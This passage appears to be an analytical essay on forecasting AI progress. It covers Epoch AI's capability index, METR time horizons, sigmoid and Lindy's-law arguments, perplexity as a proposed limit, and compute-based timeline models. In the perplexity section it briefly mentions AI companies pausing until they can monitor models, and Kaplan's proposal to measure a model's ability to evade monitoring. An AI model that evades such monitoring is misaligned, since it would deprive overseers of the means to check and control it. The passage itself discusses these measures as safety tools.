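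Epoch AI tested the curves with a hindcast. It fitted them to all the data up to a cut-off date, forecast later results, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. The first cut-off was in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which used all the main releases from three leading companies instead of only record-setting models, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

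On three of the four metrics, other trends predicted better than a straight line. For the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics combined, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any single metric, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the test can't establish a precise growth rate.

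The straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no other tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. However, the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

If reasoning models count as a new paradigm, the trend continued through the change of technique, but at a different rate. A forecaster who extended the ECI trend in early 2024 would have been right that models would keep improving, but increasingly wrong about how much. ImageNet error rates had followed the same pattern after 2012. The result also qualifies the case for ignoring how a technology works, because the most accurate curve sorted models by how their developers had trained them. Knowing the training method became useful only once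 there were enough reasoning models to fit a second line. Before then, a forecaster would have needed to predict both the jump and the new slope.

The cause of the change is also unclear. In the same few months, developers made more use of reinforcement learning, let models spend more computing power on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. In the blog post *Straight lines on graphs*, a METR researcher doubts that reinforcement learning was the main reason METR's trend steepened. METR needs tasks that a computer can check easily, and so do developers who train models by reinforcement learning. METR's tasks may therefore have come to resemble the training tasks, in which case progress across a wider range of work would have been slower. The researcher also considers luck a possible explanation, because there were only about twenty useful data points. Luck has become less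 plausible as new models have continued the faster trend.

The rate may have changed again since then, without any obvious new paradigm. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to AI research probably explained most of the speed-up. If so, forecasters can't assume the rate will stay constant until the next change of method.

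### Objections to the scales

Claims about acceleration depend on the units. A gain from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large as one from 160 to 170 only if the logistic formula holds for every benchmark, and a different S-shaped formula could stretch parts of the scale. New results can also shift old scores, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 in the November newsletter.

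Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the rapid growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well above 30 minutes.

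A forecaster who doesn't know whether a scale's units measure equal amounts of capability can partly avoid the problem by predicting dates. The date when a model first completes half of all week-long tasks is the same on any scale. The choice of scale still affects the prediction, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. Hindcasts can show which scale has given better forecasts, but they can't show that its units are equal.

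A more practical objection is that both measures favour tasks that are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which is more like real work. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

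METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The usual reply is that ability differs between kinds of work but the rate of improvement doesn't. METR has measured time horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends at different levels. *Straight lines on graphs* starts by assuming the same of skills such as writing and choosing good research questions, and expects their horizons to double every three to seven months too. If that is right, a low score on messy work means a delay, since a skill whose horizon is c times shorter than the measured one, but grows at the same rate, will reach any given length log₂(c) doublings later.

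*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives figures for c by comparing horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These gaps amount to a little over five doublings, which would take about fifteen months at the recent rate and about three years at the long-run rate.

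Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations had predicted. If that continues, the gap is not a fixed delay, so the reply fails. Four months is a short period to judge from, and he compared the data with an extrapolation far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. But the data come from real work, which makes this the most direct challenge so far to the idea that all skills improve at a similar rate.

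A single number also hides differences between models. On Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for writing code would have picked the weaker one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities, but use it because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well. The differences matter less for a long-term forecast, since a few points are only a few months of progress at the recent rate.

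Epoch AI found a larger gap when it gave models tasks drawn from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level when they analysed a data centre. When people graded the work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

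The test covers one organisation's tasks and has no earlier results, so it can't show how fast models are improving. Scores for meeting a demanding standard can also stay at zero while the work gets steadily better, much as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did before they jumped. The test does show that a model with a record ECI score may still be unable to replace a researcher. Until measures of this kind have track records, extrapolations from the ECI and from time horizons are better supported for work that a computer can check.

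### Perplexity, a metric tied to one paradigm

OpenAI has proposed a different measure, which would be used to set limits for AI companies. In an essay of 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the companies should agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. The main measure would be a model's *loss* after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it is also lower for models that predict text better.

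The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes how OpenAI measures general AI capability. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

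Perplexity needs no human timings and can be measured before the later stages of training. But it applies only to systems that predict text, so a forecaster could not use it to compare a language model with a successor that works differently. It also misses much of what happens to language models after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to the proposal on 4 December by comparing OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists some of his figures.

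| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but the two reasoning models, o1 and o3, were far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but still scored lower than both reasoning models. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

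A forecaster who relied on perplexity would have seen almost no progress for nearly three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. During those years the ECI and METR's time horizons rose faster than before. Measurement error might account for part of the plateau, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments and has little held-out code. But such an error would not explain why models with the same loss differed so much in capability.

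In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the figure by changing the training data or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves.

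In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, particularly if a limit left developers with no other way to improve their models.

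Kaplan proposes that companies use several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Unlike perplexity, all three would still apply to a system that did not work by predicting text.

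## Whether language models will run out, and whether that would slow the trend

The ECI and METR's time horizons have so far recorded almost only the progress of language models. Some researchers argue that this makes them a poor guide to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning software that can do any mental work a person can. They think language models have a limit somewhere short of AGI, and that only a new paradigm can get past it. New paradigms take a long, or at least unpredictable, time to arrive. If these researchers are right, even a steep trend is little help in predicting when AGI will come.

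The conclusion depends on every one of these steps, and people who are confident about the ceiling don't all agree about the wait.

### A ceiling below human-level generality

Yann LeCun, the neural network pioneer, is the best-known proponent of the view that language models will stall before reaching human-level intelligence. In January 2026 he said that the field is "never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs" (large language models), according to Fortune (2026). In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human level "complete BS". He expects the next advance to come from *world models*, which learn, largely from video, to predict the results of actions and can therefore plan. LeCun has a financial stake in the question, since his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

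His latest argument, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), compares a model's training data with what a child sees. A large model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text about a word long) of roughly three bytes each, which is nearly all the text on the public internet:

20–30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60–90 trillion bytes

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two million bytes a second:

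16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million bytes = 115 trillion bytes

LeCun rounds both totals to 100 trillion and concludes that text alone can never produce human-level AI.

Since the totals are about equal, the argument depends on the kind of data rather than the amount. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to reason and plan. Developers also now train models on images as well as text, and use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

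LeCun's evidence from robotics is stronger. In Seoul in October, he pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he also granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where he thinks sequences are more predictable. 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026) reports that he said the same day that, outside those two fields, AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated.

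That is a large exception, because programming is much of the work of building better AI, and models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which takes more than repeating what people already know. LeCun's ceiling is a serious concern for forecasts of household robots, since the trends in the ECI and time horizons cover very little physical work, but it is much less relevant to forecasts of software engineering.

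A more specific reason to expect a ceiling in office work is that success there can be hard to check. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Hong, at Epoch AI, found that models still do poorly on such work. They may be lagging, though, rather than no longer improving.

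Evidence from inside one leading company suggests that progress is not close to a limit. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns in its November assessment of Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR discloses this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), along with the fact that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

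### Whether the new paradigm has already arrived

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AGI will need *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules like those programmers write by hand. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued that language models won't reach AGI alone. But he also thinks the shift to neurosymbolic systems has begun. In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code leaked, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that "the paradigm has changed." He described a 3,167-line file at the centre of Claude Code, with 486 branch points nested up to twelve levels deep, and credited the agent's success to such rules instead of to scaling.

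If he is right, there is less reason to expect a long wait, because this new paradigm arrived while language models were still improving, with no visible pause. Time horizons already cover such hybrids, since METR tests each model inside software that gives it tools, and lists Claude Code among the options. Marcus can reply that rules are only the first of four steps he set out in 2020, and that the other three are still to come.

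His diagnosis is doubtful, though. Almost all software contains branching rules, so finding them in Claude Code doesn't show that its ability comes from them. A better test would run a weak model and a strong one inside the same program. If the ability came mostly from the rules, the two should perform about equally well.

Case and Danger present a rival to language models, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot has no neural network and searches for short programs to explain a puzzle. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural program that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it scored 31.5%. Both scores are far below those of the best language models, which had passed 90% by July 2026. AlexNot would compare much better on puzzles solved per dollar, but Case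 and Danger call it a proof of concept and don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

By November, Marcus was writing mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) accepts that language models may be improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He cites steep falls in AI-related shares and a reported cost of $10 billion to develop the Claude 5.5 models. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. A loss of funding could slow the trend even if language models have no technical ceiling, just as aircraft stopped getting faster when nobody would pay for the next generation. It would also leave less money for finding a successor to language models.

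### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, gave the argument a statistical form. They took METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, which is another name for an S-curve:

h(d) = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

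Here h is the time horizon of a model released on date d, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The estimated inflection point, or midpoint, was 6 June 2025. But METR had fitted a sigmoid to earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the horizon of a model released near that point gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve typically missed a model's horizon by about five minutes. Doubling GPT-5's figure therefore puts the ceiling at no more than about five hours.

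Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components:

h(d) = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂r(d))

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Each follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

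A series of S-curves can look like an exponential when the components multiply, because the percentage growth of a product is approximately the sum of the growth rates of its parts. Ge and colleagues prove, in effect, that with k identical sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced, growth starts at k times the rate of a single component, falls by one component's share each time a component passes its inflection point, and ends near zero. Only a new component can restore growth. They say the forecast therefore depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and that answering this requires knowledge of the field. The fitted curve is no evidence that new paradigms are slow to arrive, because the researchers assume in their model that none will.

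The single sigmoid fitted the horizons much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But this comparison measures errors in minutes, so the latest models dominate it. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors, while a tenfold error on a six-second horizon adds less than one. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every model equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their two-component model has more parameters, and that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it. They meant to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

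The table compares both curves with later estimates. The forecasts are approximate. Those for the two-component model are based on a doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level, because that model stays close to METR's trend until July 2026. That gives about six hours in early June. From there, each component could at most double, so the horizon could never reach 25 hours.

| Model | Date | Single sigmoid | Two components | Estimated horizon |
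|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Under 5 hours | About 3 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Under 5 hours | About 4 hours | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | Under 5 hours | Under 25 hours | About a work week |

There was already evidence against the single sigmoid before the preprint appeared. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Ge and colleagues did not include that model. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint. Even the low end of the range Cotra gives for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above the sigmoid's ceiling.

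The two-component forecast lasted longer because it did not predict a plateau until the summer. By February it was already too low, but so was METR's long-run trend. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Horizons this long are hard to measure, but the two-component model could be right only if a 40-hour estimate were at least 60% too high.

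Ge and colleagues were partly right about base ability, since the perplexity of OpenAI's models leveled off for nearly three years. But it then began to fall again without any change of paradigm, which doesn't fit a sigmoid, because a sigmoid stays flat once it has leveled off.

Another forecast of a slowdown has yet to be settled. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of spending on computing. A developer that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a great deal by moving resources from elsewhere, but once the share is large, the amount can grow only about as fast as the developer's total computing. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months,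 the same as the November figure, so the slowdown had not started by November.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, looked much further ahead. They fitted a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of AI, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. They found that growth in the present wave was fastest around 2024, and they expect the wave to fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives. Counts of research papers gave similar dates. Neither count measures how capable the systems are, so the best ones could still improve rapidly even if fewer new systems appear each year.

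### How long the wait might be

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered both versions of the argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* in May 2026. He put the paper by Ge and colleagues at the top of a list of forecasts that had predicted a leveling off too early, above years of official forecasts about solar power. He accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but objects that forecasters keep placing the bend around the time they make their forecasts.

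Lindy's law, his rule of thumb for trends that nobody understands, follows from a short argument. Suppose that a trend will last L years in total and that we look at it at a random moment. The fraction F that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If x years have passed, L is x/F. The trend lasts more than t further years if x/F is greater than x + t, which means that F is less than x/(x + t). The chance of this is

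P(lasting more than t further years) = x / (x + t)

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, so the trend is seven years old. The chance of it lasting two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies the same rule to the wait for the next paradigm. The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three more years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. An advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Even someone who is sure that AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore not assume that AGI is far off.

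The answers depend heavily on the choice of starting date, as the table shows for 2026.

| Starting point | Years so far | Chance of an end, or a comparable advance, within 2 years | 25% chance within | 25% chance of taking longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 8 months | 6 years |
| Scaling, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 2.3 years | 21 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 3 years | 27 years |
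| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 5.3 years | 48 years |

The rule also assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment and know nothing else about how long such trends last. Neither assumption is quite true of AI, because people write about a trend when something dramatic is happening, and they know a good deal about budgets, chips and training methods.

Alternatively, advances might arrive at random at a constant average rate. If transformer-sized advances come once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years is 28%, close to Alexander's 25%. But the chance of waiting more than 27 years is 5%, compared with 25% under Lindy's law.

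Alexander's own list of landmarks is evidence for the longer waits, since it has nothing between multi-layer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years into that gap, Lindy's law would have given a 21% chance that it would last at least another 34 years, as it did. A constant rate of one advance every nine years would have given about 2%. The gap exists partly because he leaves out backpropagation, the training procedure that became popular in 1986. But the same rule that gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years also gives a 25% chance that it takes until after 2053.

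Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than the rule suggests. Later discoveries may be harder, but fields attract more researchers as they grow, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel. AI now has far more researchers than before, and AI systems are starting to help them. By contrast, in an older remark reprinted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), Chollet says that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the industry came to concentrate on language models. Alexander agrees that the leading companies won't risk new paradigms while scaling works, but he expects them to change course within months if scaling stops working.

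How much this matters depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. A horizon that starts at a 40-hour work week and doubles every 3.6 months reaches a work year of about 2,000 hours in 20 months. Lindy's law, applied to a trend that began in 2019, gives about a one in five chance that the trend ends before then. If it continues, language models will reach that horizon without a new paradigm, so how long a new paradigm takes to arrive doesn't affect that forecast. The wait may matter a great deal for forecasts of AGI, or of a robot that can do housework.

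### Where a successor would start

Alexander also claims that a new paradigm will most likely start where language models stop and continue at the same rate. The first part is true almost by definition, because a new paradigm joins the envelope curve only when it reaches the old one's level. Before that, it may spend years at a much lower level, as convolutional networks did.

Progress can therefore pause if language models stall before a successor is ready. Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try out the ideas they already have. In speech recognition, the nearest precedent, the stall lasted about seven years. But research funding for speech had shrunk at the time, whereas AI companies now have enormous budgets and a strong incentive to spend them on whatever works. That makes a seven-year stall less likely, as long as investors keep funding them through the confusion.

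He also argues that a new paradigm would scale up quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of those years building up to the necessary scale, and the data centres now exist. This is plausible for a method that runs on the same chips and can learn from data that companies already have. It is less plausible for robots that must learn by handling objects, because gathering years of physical experience takes longer than reassigning chips.

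### A successor that outruns the trend

The point about scaling up also undermines the prediction of an unchanged rate. If a new paradigm brought as much improvement as the transformer did in its first five years, but companies scaled it up in one year, progress during that year would be five times as fast. Progress clearly sped up in three of the six earlier cases in AI, so a forecaster has about as much reason to expect a faster rate as an unchanged one.

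Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, expects a much larger jump. He thinks language models will stall short of AGI and be succeeded by a brain-like algorithm that learns continually from experience. He expects that getting from the first unimpressive versions of this algorithm to superhuman ones would take very little further research. He therefore agrees with the sceptics that language models have a ceiling, but his forecast is more alarming than a straight extrapolation.

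Companies freeze a language model's adjustable numbers before they release it, so it can take notes on the job but can't build up skill as an employee does. Byrnes argues that a system trained to imitate people can't become a real continual learner, and he believes later stages of training can't change that. Readers debated his reasoning under Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten. One who agrees with Byrnes points out that today's superhuman systems learned continually within narrow domains, and expects a general learner to become superintelligent quickly. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself. But few real tasks provide a clear result within minutes, as a game of Go does.

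Another reader objects that models already learn continually during reinforcement learning, so if that were enough to cause runaway improvement, it would be visible by now. The discussion also included a reason such a paradigm might be hard to see coming. A system that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that people learn from five or ten. Nobody would buy it, and it would score close to zero on most measures of performance. If researchers then made it a hundred times more efficient, it would learn as efficiently as people do, and someone extrapolating from the best available scores would have had no warning.

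LeCun also expects a new paradigm, but not a jump. According to 박, he said in Seoul that AI will evolve gradually across many fields and that a superhuman system can't appear suddenly. He and Byrnes agree that language models will not reach human level, but they draw opposite conclusions about how fast the next paradigm will advance.

A stall would make a forecast too high and a faster successor would make it too low, and which effect is larger depends on the date being forecast. Suppose that time horizons stop growing for three years at the end of 2026, and that a successor to language models then doubles them every 1.8 months, twice as fast as now. Time horizons would catch up with the old trend line at the end of 2032 and then pass it. An extrapolation of the old trend would therefore be too high for 2028 and too low for 2035.

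## When knowledge of the technology improves the forecast

Forecasters have almost no record of progress to extrapolate from for tasks that AI systems can hardly do at all, such as housework. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, recommends asking what such a task requires: how much computing the human brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and how expensive it is to check whether an attempt succeeded. He thinks this method is much better for tasks AI can't yet do, but that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks it already does with some competence.

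Forecasts that extend existing trends can miss new abilities, such as programming. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI systems could do. It did not include programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images. A forecaster who extended the trends of 2016 would have expected better image labelling and speech transcription, but would have had no trend in programming to extend.

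Someone who looked at requirements would have found programming promising. Programmers had already published an enormous amount of code, and a computer can test a program in seconds. People are also probably inefficient at programming, because it is a recent skill. According to Moravec's paradox, machines have most trouble with skills that evolution refined over very long periods, such as seeing and grasping, and less with recent ones such as arithmetic. But none of this would have shown when machines would learn to program. Once models could write short programs, METR's time horizons showed how fast they were improving, which nobody could have worked out from the brain or the supply of code.

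Knowing how current machines work can also mislead forecasters. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne reasoned that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, and so would do best at problems people could specify precisely. Erdil treats this as an error of extrapolation, but it was equally an error of engineering knowledge, because their reasoning accurately described the programs of the day and deep learning then made it obsolete. His method avoids this error by studying the task and the brain, which stay the same when AI methods change.

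### What the brain implies

Erdil's calculation starts from a common estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A person of 30 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning everything an adult knows takes at most

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ calculations

The largest training runs passed that figure in about 2023 without producing a machine that could do everything a person can. Erdil concludes that the brain still has the better learning algorithm. Evolution found that algorithm, and thermodynamics limits the useful computation in evolution's search to less than about 10⁴⁵ calculations.

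He then assumes that the computing needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10⁴⁵ and the amount researchers have used so far, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰. If the total starts at 10³⁰ and rises a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the real probability is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing.

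The figure depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed no more than 10³⁶ calculations, the same reasoning would give 50% before any discount. The brain shows that human-level ability is physically possible with affordable hardware, but it puts only very loose limits on when AI will reach that level.

### Forecasts from computing power

Since the 1980s, forecasters have tried to use facts about the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises these attempts. In 1988 Moravec compared the brain's speed with the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI in 2010, a date he later changed to 2040. Kurzweil used the same method in 1999 and predicted 2029.

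In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system like the brain, not just to run one. She also allowed for better algorithms by counting *effective compute*, which is the actual computing multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. A training run whose algorithms are three times as efficient counts as three times as large. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

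Tom Davidson's later model added the effect of AI on AI research and gave a date of 2040. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated inputs the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecast built on causes still has to extrapolate trends in its inputs, and the early errors came partly from doing this too cautiously.

### A capability trend with its causes added

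The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines both methods. In its model, the group extends the trend in METR's time horizons and guesses what horizon would amount to an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The next step is to replace the date axis with effective compute, so that the trend can bend when its causes change. If C is training compute and A is software efficiency, effective compute is C × A. The model projects C from forecasts of investment and chip supply, and expects its growth to slow eventually. For A it uses an equation from the economics of research:

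dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R

Here R is research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of efficiency is proportional to R/A^β. If β were 2, then to keep the percentage growth constant, researchers would have to quadruple their effort every time efficiency doubled.

Research effort depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its *research taste*, its skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. AI that writes code speeds up experiments, though computing power still limits their number. AI with good taste also makes each experiment more valuable. The model's next milestone is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which makes even the best human researchers unnecessary. Each gain in efficiency produces more capable AI, which adds to research effort, so the trend can bend upwards as well as downwards.

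The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Many of those values are guesses, and some greatly affect the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of them, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

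The structure of the model matters just as much. With one forecaster's median values, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model predicted a slightly stronger kind of automated programmer in January 2027, while its December 2025 model predicted it in December 2031. About two years of the five-year delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. Another year came from treating computing power for experiments as a limit, which the earlier model had not done. The project says such improvements to the model changed its forecasts more than new evidence did.

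### A slowdown that didn't come

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the December model, predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing budget. *METR Time Horizons* made the same argument a little later. But by April the AI Futures Project was shortening its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

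In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a measure that is closer to what they wanted to predict. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no effect. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and a threshold of 20 for the Automated Coder. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

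log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028.

Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier, November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. All three used the same model and had the same evidence. Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave him similar dates, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

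### The November update

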